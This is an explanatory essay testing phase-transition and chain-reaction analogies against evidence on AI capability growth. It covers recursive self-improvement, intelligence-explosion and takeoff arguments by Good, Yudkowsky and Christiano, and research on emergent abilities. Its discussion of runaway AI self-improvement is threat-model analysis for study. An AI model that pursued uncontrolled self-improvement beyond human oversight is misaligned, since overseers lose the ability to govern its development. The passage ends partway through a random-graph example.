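# Testing phase-transition and criticality analogies against the evidence on AI capability growth

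## What do the physical analogies say about AI progress, and which parts can be tested?

People who write about artificial intelligence often compare its progress to one of two physical processes. The first is a phase transition. Water stays liquid as it cools, then turns to ice at 0 °C, and a model that developers gradually enlarge might gain an ability just as abruptly. The second is a nuclear chain reaction. Each fission in a mass of uranium can set off others, and AI systems that help design better AI systems might set off a series of improvements that continues without further human effort.

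The chain-reaction picture, once speculation, now appears in company statements. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic sees its models speeding up coding, debugging and research, which would probably create a feedback loop. A month earlier, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described laboratories as close to automating their research cycle, with humans still involved but design cycles getting shorter.

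Taken seriously, the physical analogies imply that a threshold exists, that improvement feeds back with a certain strength, and that each round of feedback takes a certain time. These claims are more specific than "progress may be fast", and researchers can try to measure the threshold, the strength and the time.

Most of the measurements concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by having it predict the next word in a large amount of text and adjusting the parameters after each error. The loss is the average size of those errors (strictly, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word), so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring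 rule, used to measure what a model can do with its skill at prediction.

### Phase transitions

A phase transition is a change in a system's collective state at a critical value of some quantity, called the control parameter. Physicists vary the control parameter and track the change with an order parameter, a measured quantity that is near zero in one phase and clearly non-zero in the other. In iron, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation. Above about 770 °C, the iron's atomic magnets point in random directions and cancel out. Below that temperature, they line up within regions, and the iron can act as a magnet.

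Each iron atom tends to align with its neighbours, while heat shakes it out of line. The balance between the two shifts smoothly with temperature, and no single atom behaves differently at the critical temperature of 770 °C. The simplest textbook model describes this with one equation, m = tanh(gm), where m is the magnetisation as a fraction of its maximum and g is the critical temperature divided by the actual one, both measured from absolute zero. When g is below 1, the only solution is m = 0. In this model, iron 1% below the critical temperature already has 17% of its full magnetisation, and iron 10% below has just over half.

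The number g is a feedback gain, which is the proportional change that returns after one trip round a loop divided by the proportional change sent in. If something aligns a few atoms, their neighbours follow and return g times the original alignment. The disturbance dies out if g is below 1, but if g is above 1 it grows until the atoms have little alignment left to gain.

In the AI version, the control parameter is usually training compute, and the order parameter is a score on some task at which small models fail. Researchers dispute whether such scores really jump or only appear to because of the scoring rule. Physicists also use the term "phase transition" more strictly than most people do, for a change that grows sharper as the system gets larger. The transition ends when the iron reaches its new magnetisation and stays there, so by analogy we would expect a step in ability at some scale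 but have no reason to expect the next step to come sooner.

### Chain reactions and their clock

A chain reaction has no such resting place built into its arithmetic. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, and many of these escape or end up in material that does not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Below 1 the reaction is subcritical and dies away. At exactly 1 it is critical and holds its level, and above 1 it is supercritical and grows exponentially. Starting from a million fissions, the number after n generations is a million times k to the power n:

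| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 100 | 905,000 | 1,105,000 |
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 2,717,000 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 21.9 billion |

The gap between the two reactions eventually becomes enormous, but it takes a long time to develop. After a hundred generations they still differ by only about a fifth.

The duration of a hundred generations depends on the generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes. At k = 1.001, a reaction needs 693 generations to double. Nave, in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, assumes a generation time of a thousandth of a second, which gives a doubling every 0.69 seconds. BYU's *Lecture 19 notes*, from a reactor course, use a neutron lifetime about five times shorter, so the same k produces a 117-fold rise in one second, which is too fast for any operator to respond to.

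Reactors can be controlled because a small share of their neutrons arrive late. Fission releases more than 99% of its neutrons immediately, and these are called prompt neutrons. The fragments emit the rest as they decay, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds, according to training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In Nave's example, 0.65% of the neutrons arrive 14 seconds late on average. This raises the average generation time to 0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 14, or about 0.092 seconds, and lengthens the doubling time from 0.69 to 63.8 seconds, with k unchanged. Delayed neutrons slow the growth this much only while prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction. If k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, the reactor is "prompt critical" and the reaction grows on the much shorter timescale of prompt neutrons.

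The first self-sustaining pile, run by Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, stayed well inside that margin. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account for the US government, gives its k as about 1.0006 with every neutron absorber removed. At that k, the reaction rate takes some 1,155 generations to double, or a little under two minutes at Nave's figure of 0.092 seconds per generation. The real pile's reaction rate doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the total rise as about 16,000-fold.

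### Feedback below the threshold

A subcritical pile can sustain a steady neutron population if an outside source keeps supplying neutrons. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page of the US Department of Energy (DOE) reactor handbook, works through an example for trainee operators in which a source adds 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with k = 0.6. The first 100 produce 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22, while the source adds another 100 each time. The total rises from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and settles at 250. Each source neutron contributes 1 + k + k² + … neutrons to the final total, which equals 1/(1 − k) for k below 1.

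So a k of 0.5 doubles the source's output, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and 0.99 by a hundred. The full effect also takes longer to arrive as k approaches 1. Reaching about 97% of it takes five generations at a k of 0.5 and about 350 at 0.99.

The same sum applies to AI research. Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 0.5%, which brings 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The work of human researchers and new chips then has twice the effect it would have alone, but progress would peter out without it. If the gain rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the same outside effort would eventually yield five times as much progress as before, and the loop would still be below its threshold. A marked speed-up is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining.

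### From Turing's pile to self-improving AI

The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the analogy with an atomic pile. Turing (1950) was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He allowed that a person might inject an idea into a machine, which would respond and then fall quiet, as a pile below critical size does when a neutron enters it. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds build a whole theory from it. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He made no great claims for the passage, which he counted among his "recitations tending to produce belief". His multiplication factor also counts ideas within one mind and does not cover machines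 that build machines.

That step came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing. In 1965 Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. He argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could therefore design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument depends on the unstated premise that each improvement makes possible another at least as large. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied this premise as the "proportionality thesis". Under this thesis, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which is a feedback gain of 1.

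Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, connected Good's thesis to Fermi's pile. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) used the Chicago experiment to suggest that an AI's intelligence could leap when it passed a critical point. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast this as a question about how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get better at thinking. If performance grows only as the logarithm of effort, each round of self-improvement adds less and the process converges, a "fizzle" with k below 1. A k slightly above 1 gives "combustion", the exponential growth familiar from the world economy, with AI as one more contributor. An "explosion" needs a *prompt* k well above 1, which means the AI would have to make large gains by quick means, such as rewriting its own software, before anyone had to build a new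 chip factory.

Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy from the nuclear pile. He judged the problem closer to economics than to physics, because uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out.

The comparison was more important to the argument in a later debate over "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it. In their written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give hugely different outputs. He noted that an almost-critical pile did exist in Chicago one hour before the critical one.

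Christiano's sentence and Yudkowsky's arithmetic can both be right, because the arithmetic depends on thousands of generations. If one round of AI development takes six months, twenty rounds take ten years. If the returns from each round are simply added up, an initial improvement of 1% grows over those twenty rounds to 19.8% at a gain of 0.999 and to 20.2% at 1.001, a difference too small to detect. For the threshold to matter within a decade, the gain has to rise well above 1 or the rounds have to become much shorter. Yudkowsky did expect great self-improvement to follow mediocre self-improvement within about a month, possibly an hour. That timing can't be derived from the nuclear pile, and he based it on the speed of human evolution and cultural change.

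Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since restated the comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially. This smooth growth does little to reassure them, since k also moves smoothly from just below 1 to just above. As evidence that intelligence has thresholds, they offer the human brain, which resembles a chimpanzee's in its gross anatomy but is three or four times larger. They also grant that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie, and that their case for danger does not depend on a fast takeoff. Not knowing where the thresholds lie makes the idea hard to test, because a threshold at an unknown place is compatible with any smooth record up to now.

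### Where AI and the pile differ

Nuclear history contains two sudden changes that are easy to confuse when drawing analogies to AI, and Grace (2015) distinguished them in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. The first was a jump in explosive power. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 five million times. The jump came from the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different scale with no alternatives in between, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI. The second is the change of a single nuclear pile from inert to reactive, which is the one compared to AI self-improvement.

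Grace found that the second change explains very little of the first, even though the need for a critical mass ruled out weak atomic bombs. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation, so even gradual progress over those years would have amounted to about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. A person can therefore accept the pile as a model of self-improvement and still have no reason to cite the atomic bomb as a precedent for AI arriving suddenly.

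The pile also has two variables, while the simplest models of self-improvement have one. The fuel determines k, and k determines how fast the neutrons multiply, but adding neutrons does not change k. In a one-variable model, intelligence determines its own growth rate, for instance as dI/dt = Iᵇ. If b is below 1, percentage growth slows as I rises. If b equals 1, growth is exponential, and if b is above 1, I reaches infinity at a finite date. The same case applies at every level of intelligence, so there is no critical level to reach. Fire may be a better comparison, since the heat a fire produces also determines whether it keeps burning.

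A defender of the pile analogy can reply that real AI research also has more than one variable. The share of research tasks that AI can perform could correspond to the fuel, as could the stock of chips. People increase both for commercial reasons, and the gain might rise as they do. This seems a fair repair, but it makes the threshold an empirical question, which depends on how large the gain is now and what changes it.

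Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a reason to doubt that AI progress will behave like a runaway chain reaction. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold, and chip capacity kept doubling steadily only because the industry kept adding labour and capital. In the nuclear pile analogy, the reaction uses up its fuel. Thorstad allows that this may not greatly hinder modest advances beyond present knowledge. His argument is against growth over many orders of magnitude, where even a small loss per cycle compounds.

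In *Delayed Neutrons*, Pesce (2026) argues that delays keep AI development slow enough to govern, as late neutrons do for a reactor. Training a new generation of models takes months, building a chip plant takes three to four years, and human approvals add further delays. The physics of uranium fixes a reactor's delays, but AI developers have strong incentives to shorten theirs, and Pesce expects systems that improve while in use to remove the wait for the next training run. He proposes watching whether doubling times shrink. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the generation time a still larger role, as a condition for growth towards infinity at a finite date.

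### What could count against the analogies

Fermi's team predicted when their pile would become critical from measurements they took as they built it. According to Smyth, they left an indium foil near the centre of the pile each night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. This activity rises towards infinity as the pile nears the critical point, which made it hard to extrapolate, so they plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity. That quantity falls towards zero, and by extending the line they could predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. Reactor operators still learn a version of this method, called the 1/M plot in the DOE handbook. M is the amplification 1/(1 − k), so 1/M equals 1 − k and reaches zero exactly at the threshold.

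*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* attributes the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the rules before he stacked the bricks, and says nobody understands AI nearly so well. In Smyth's account, though, earlier experiments had put the multiplication factors too low, and the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team discovered this by taking measurements during construction. A team with imperfect numbers can therefore see a threshold approaching, provided that it knows what to plot and can separate the feedback from the outside source.

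In AI, the outside source is human labour and computing power, and both have been growing. A growing source drives capability up even when the feedback gain is low, so a steep rise in capability does not by itself show that the feedback exceeds its threshold, which needs a separate test.

| Claim | Analogy behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities switch on at thresholds | Phase transition | Finely graded scores rise gradually with training compute, and results from smaller models predict them |
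| The overall trend jumps or bends | Both | Broad measures of capability stay on one steady trend, with errors small enough that a break would show |
| Feedback gain exceeds 1 | Chain reaction | With human labour and computing power held fixed, each round of improvement is proportionally smaller than the last |
| Generation time shrinks | Chain reaction | The time from putting a model to work on research to having its improved successor stays constant or lengthens |
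| The approach to a threshold can be seen in advance | Both | Progress crosses a threshold although earlier measurements of amplification showed no rise towards it |

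## Do abilities appear suddenly as language models grow?

The idea that AI abilities undergo phase transitions grew out of a mismatch between language models' loss and their scores on particular tasks. Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, along curves that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. But on some tasks, a whole series of models might do no better than guessing until the next larger model did much better. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of these cases. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They called the pattern a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that could not be foreseen from smaller systems.

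### The evidence of 2022

Many of the cases come from few-shot prompting, in which a tester shows a model a few solved examples and then a new problem, without training the model further. In GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI published in 2020, accuracy at three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2.3 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects with four options per question, guessing averages 25%. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ operations of training compute, did clearly better than that.

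In a third task, Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model could not do this from a single example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google then trained PaLM without any significant change of the kind they had suggested. More compute was enough, as PaLM's score jumped between the 62-billion-parameter version and the 540-billion-parameter version, which was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Wei and colleagues concluded that tasks that no current model can do are prime candidates for future emergence.

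The compute thresholds varied between model families. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ training operations to do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with less than a quarter as many, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the thresholds. It was also unclear how sharp the jumps were, because the models differed widely in training compute. The largest GPT-3 model used about thirteen times as much as the second largest, so an ability that improved gradually over that range would still look like a jump on a chart with a point only at each end.

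Wei and colleagues also measured how much probability models gave to the right answers on six of the tasks. This probability rose with model size even among small models that scored near chance, so some improvement came before the scores rose.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this observation into a general explanation. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a task calls for a 30-token answer and the scorer accepts only a perfect one. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p³⁰.

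| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Wrong tokens expected in 30 | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.74 |

Between the first row and the third, the model's mistakes fall from six per answer to one and a half, while its score rises from almost zero to one in five. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

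The same formula gives the shape of the curve. Since p = e^(−loss), the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right is e^(−L × loss). To raise the score from 1% to 50%, the loss on the task has to fall 6.6-fold, whatever the length of the answer. Longer answers therefore need larger models, but once their scores start to rise, they rise no more steeply than those of shorter answers on the logarithmic scale of the usual charts. This is an approximation because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, the tokens of a real answer are not independent.

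"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. It used the four GPT-3 models then open to the public and two tasks that others had cited as emergent, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only an exact answer counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer, the models improved smoothly. The researchers also kept exact-match scoring but added more test problems, because a model that gets one problem in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. With enough problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

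Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases that an earlier annotator had marked as emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues also noted that a jump had many chances to appear by luck, since some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations to search.

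Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a cutoff, an "emergent" ability appeared. They got the same effect in networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

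The arithmetic test is the most persuasive of these because it removes a well-known jump without changing the models' outputs. The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't prove that any particular jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues state explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities and that their argument covers only some of the published cases.

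### When only a perfect answer will do

Some researchers accept the arithmetic but dispute its importance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that the measure people care about in many practical and policy settings is all-or-nothing. For example, a program with one wrong line may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise holds that a metric's mathematical smoothness matters less than what it implies about mastery of the task.

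This seems right for anyone who depends on the output. A model whose success rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.99 goes from failing most 30-step tasks to completing three-quarters of them, so people can hand more work over to it. But this threshold in usefulness is no reason to think that anything inside the model changed abruptly, and a developer who tracked p could have predicted it.

Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because these questions involve no long chain of tokens that must all be right. Wei and colleagues had already noted that a lack of partial credit could not account for jumps on such tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points to the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. In its example, a model gives the correct answer out of four a probability of 0.4. If it spreads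 the other 0.6 evenly, the correct answer ranks first and the model scores 1. If it puts all 0.6 on a single wrong answer, it scores 0. The probability of the correct answer can therefore rise steadily while the score moves erratically, so predicting the score also requires predicting how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps remain after researchers switch to smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on twelve benchmarks against each model's loss on that text, called the pretraining loss, instead of against its size. Models of every size fell on the same curve, so a small model trained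 for a long time performed like a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

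Du and colleagues rescored the two examinations with continuous measures to see whether the threshold would disappear. It remained when they used the average probability that a model gave to the correct option. The result was less clear with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, because this score also improved before the threshold. They reply that a better Brier score need not mean better performance on the task, and a simple calculation supports them. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, where lower is better. If it spreads its confidence evenly, it scores 0.75, even though it knows no more of the answers. This also weakens one of the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score.

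Snell and colleagues also saw emergence on MMLU and on a test of common sense, even when they used a probability-based measure. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a related pattern in much smaller models. Models of different sizes began to continue a sequence from memory at nearly the same pretraining loss, although the larger ones needed fewer training examples to reach that loss.

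Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat until the loss falls to 2.2, then climb gradually. This makes forecasting from small models difficult, because their flat scores don't show where improvement will begin. Since loss falls predictably with training compute, each such threshold in loss corresponds to a critical amount of compute.

However, that amount holds only for one training recipe. Du and colleagues kept the text, the tokens and the architecture fixed. Snell and colleagues compared two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, which differ only in their training text. The V2 series rose above chance on MMLU earlier, even when both series were measured by their loss on the same outside text. Du and colleagues also mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it had more training text and better filtering. The critical compute falls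 as methods improve, so effective compute is a better control parameter than raw compute.

### Identical models that learn different things

A weakness of all these charts is that they usually show only one model at each size. A "seed" determines the random numbers that training starts from and other chance details, such as the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* what would happen if someone trained the same model hundreds of times.

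In one study, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a general method of addition and one that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common outcome changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network per size will probably see something close to the most common outcome and report a jump, although a different seed can produce a smooth trend across the same sizes.

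Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still fell into two groups, so scoring alone does not explain the jumps. They also found a real threshold in size. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. Attention heads are the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so a chart of single runs would have shown the threshold in the wrong place.

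Their evidence from full language models is weaker. Training a large model 80 times costs too much, so they took existing Qwen2.5 models, scrambled only the top of the network and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the scores of the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored around chance or better. But the split was largely between copies that had learned to reply in the multiple-choice format and copies that had not. Learning the format is a limited ability, although other researchers had already traced the original jumps on MMLU partly to it.

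In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of language models with ten complete training runs at each size. They tracked simple skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some runs of the smallest models, which start at 14 million parameters, never learned the sequence task, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million. The time of learning varied from run to run and was earlier on average in larger models.

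When a skill did appear, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This is the probability itself, so a harsh scoring rule cannot have caused the jump. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy saved just after a skill appeared, imposed them on the copy saved just before, and recovered most of the skill. The repetition task needs both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that finds what to copy.

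A skill that depends on several parts working together should appear late and all at once. In these experiments, model size changes how soon and how reliably the skill appears.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Most of this evidence concerns models trained only to predict text. Reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, also go through a stage of reinforcement learning. They attempt problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In this stage, an all-or-nothing score can affect the training itself, because the model learns from the score.

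Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a family of programming puzzles in an invented language so that the puzzles could not have appeared in any model's training data. Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning that gave credit only for perfect programs failed because there were no successes to reinforce. Giving partial credit for each test a program passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Sun and colleagues then went back to giving credit only for perfect programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for around 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model could eventually solve essentially every puzzle in the family.

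The wait was probably so long because the model rarely succeeded at first. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the model produces a correct program about once in 13 steps. At 1%, it produces nearly eight in every step. The model learns from these successes, which makes further successes more likely, until it has little left to learn. A chain reaction has the same kind of feedback, though here it occurs within a single training run and the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

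How abrupt learning looks depends on the training problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified one-layer network that learns to chain many small steps together. If the training set contains problems of every length, each length becomes learnable while slightly shorter ones still provide a signal, so progress is steady. With large gaps between lengths, the network stalls on a plateau before each jump. They found the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers, depending on whether the training set covered a full range of digit lengths or only a few. Commercial training mixes problems of many difficulties, which would tend to make progress smoother, but a skill could still appear suddenly if the mixture contains no easier related problems.

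Both results concern jumps during training, so they do not show that making a reasoning model slightly larger will abruptly improve its abilities.

### How far ahead can researchers predict a jump?

A model that appears to lack an ability may just succeed very rarely. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) tests this by having small models attempt a problem repeatedly until they succeed. Success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary benchmark would record as zero, improved steadily as the models grew. On most tasks, the logarithm of the success rate shrank towards zero as a power of model size, as the formula e^(−L × loss) implies if the loss follows a power law. A forecast based on this pattern differed from the larger model's actual score on a code-writing task by only 0.05%.

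On a few tasks, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the formula predicts, a pattern the paper calls "accelerated emergence". The scoring rule cannot account for all of the steepness on those tasks. The method also cannot practically measure a success rate as low as one in a billion, because doing so would take too many attempts.

Snell and colleagues used another method for tasks on which current models perform at chance. They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning moved the elbow earlier, so that weaker models rose above chance, and more examples moved it further. They measured how the elbow shifted as they reduced the number of examples, and used this to estimate where it would lie without fine-tuning. Using only models with three billion parameters, they predicted where models with seven and 13 billion would begin to succeed on four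 benchmarks.

This gives little warning. Snell and colleagues could predict emergence on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less training compute than the first model to succeed, and on mathematical word problems with 3.9 times less. On the other two benchmarks, the factors were 2.3 and 1.9. OpenAI had reported predictions across a 1,000-fold difference in compute for abilities that small models already show to some degree. A four-fold lead would not have covered the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models, or the roughly eight-fold gap between the PaLM models before and after the jump on Word in Context.

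In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. This frontier followed a smooth S-shaped curve as compute increased. On four of the benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also held for the next generation, with the share of newer models below it less than two percentage points from the expected 98%. On hard mathematics, the frontier kept rising over time, as later models scored higher with the same compute.

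Zhang and colleagues made these checks within the range of compute that the older models covered. The checks show that the relation between compute and the best scores is smooth and mostly stable in that range, but not whether it bends sharply beyond the largest model. Taking the best of many models also removes most of the effect of unlucky training runs, which may be why the frontier looks so much smoother than the single runs of Zhao and of Baherwani.

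Forecasts within a single training run can instead rely on a simpler component that forms before the ability does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds, and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. An attention head that looks back at the previous token always formed first. Its appearance forecast the skill about 975 steps ahead, or some 15% of the run, and the order in which the networks formed this head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned the skill. The best warning from the training loss came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

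Howe then designed an artificial language in which the early component was useful on its own. In ten networks that could never acquire the full skill, the component still formed and set off a false alarm every time. Requiring a second sign as well, a slight early improvement in the behaviour itself, removed the false alarms. This is one researcher's work on tiny networks, and it tested a skill whose parts others had already identified. Howe knew which quantity to plot, as Fermi did in 1942. Nobody yet knows which quantity to plot for most of the abilities that worry or interest people.

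### Which threshold claim survives?

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, partly because two claims are often treated as one. There is now good evidence that a particular skill can appear within a short stretch of one training run, at least in small models, even under measures that do not depend on a harsh scoring rule. The evidence is mostly against the broader claim that abilities in general appear suddenly at a critical amount of training compute. Many of the original examples improved gradually when scored more finely, and the rest have thresholds that shift with the training text, the method and the seed. No ability of language models has been found to have a constant threshold comparable to the temperature at which every sample of pure iron becomes magnetic.

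Some abilities could appear suddenly even while overall progress stays smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and others that predicting text consists of many separate subtasks, each of which a network either has or has not learned. The loss averages over all the subtasks, so learning any one of them has no visible effect on it. But performance on a task that requires several subtasks together would stay at chance until the network learned the last of them.

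If networks learn roughly this way, a smooth curve for overall capability is little help in predicting when a particular skill, dangerous or useful, will appear. A sudden gain on one benchmark is also poor evidence that AI as a whole is about to jump, because other skills appear at different times.

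## Do sudden changes in neural networks meet the physicist's definition of a phase transition?

Physicists test for a phase transition by comparing systems of several sizes, because a steep curve alone doesn't prove one. In any real piece of iron, the magnetisation changes smoothly with temperature, even if it changes quickly, because the piece is finite. The curve would have a perfectly sharp corner only if the piece were unlimited in size. Physicists call a change a phase transition if it keeps getting sharper as the system grows, and a crossover if the sharpness levels off, so that the change would stay smooth even at unlimited size.

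### The random graph as a worked example

A random graph is one of the simplest systems with a phase transition. It consists of a large number of points, n, with pairs of them linked at random. The control parameter is c, the average number of links per point. When c is low, the points form many small clusters, but when c is higher, one giant cluster contains a sizeable share of them. This share, S, is the order parameter.

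A point lies outside the giant cluster only if none of its neighbours belongs to the cluster. When the links are random, this has probability exp(−cS), so S = 1 − exp(−cS). S = 0 always solves this equation, and a second, positive solution appears only when c is above 1.

| Average links per point (c) | Share of points in the giant cluster (S) | Average size of the cluster around a point outside the giant one |
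|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

The curve of S has a corner at c = 1, where its slope changes abruptly from 0 to 2. This corner makes the change a phase transition, even though S itself does not jump. At c = 1.01, the giant cluster still holds only about 2% of the points.

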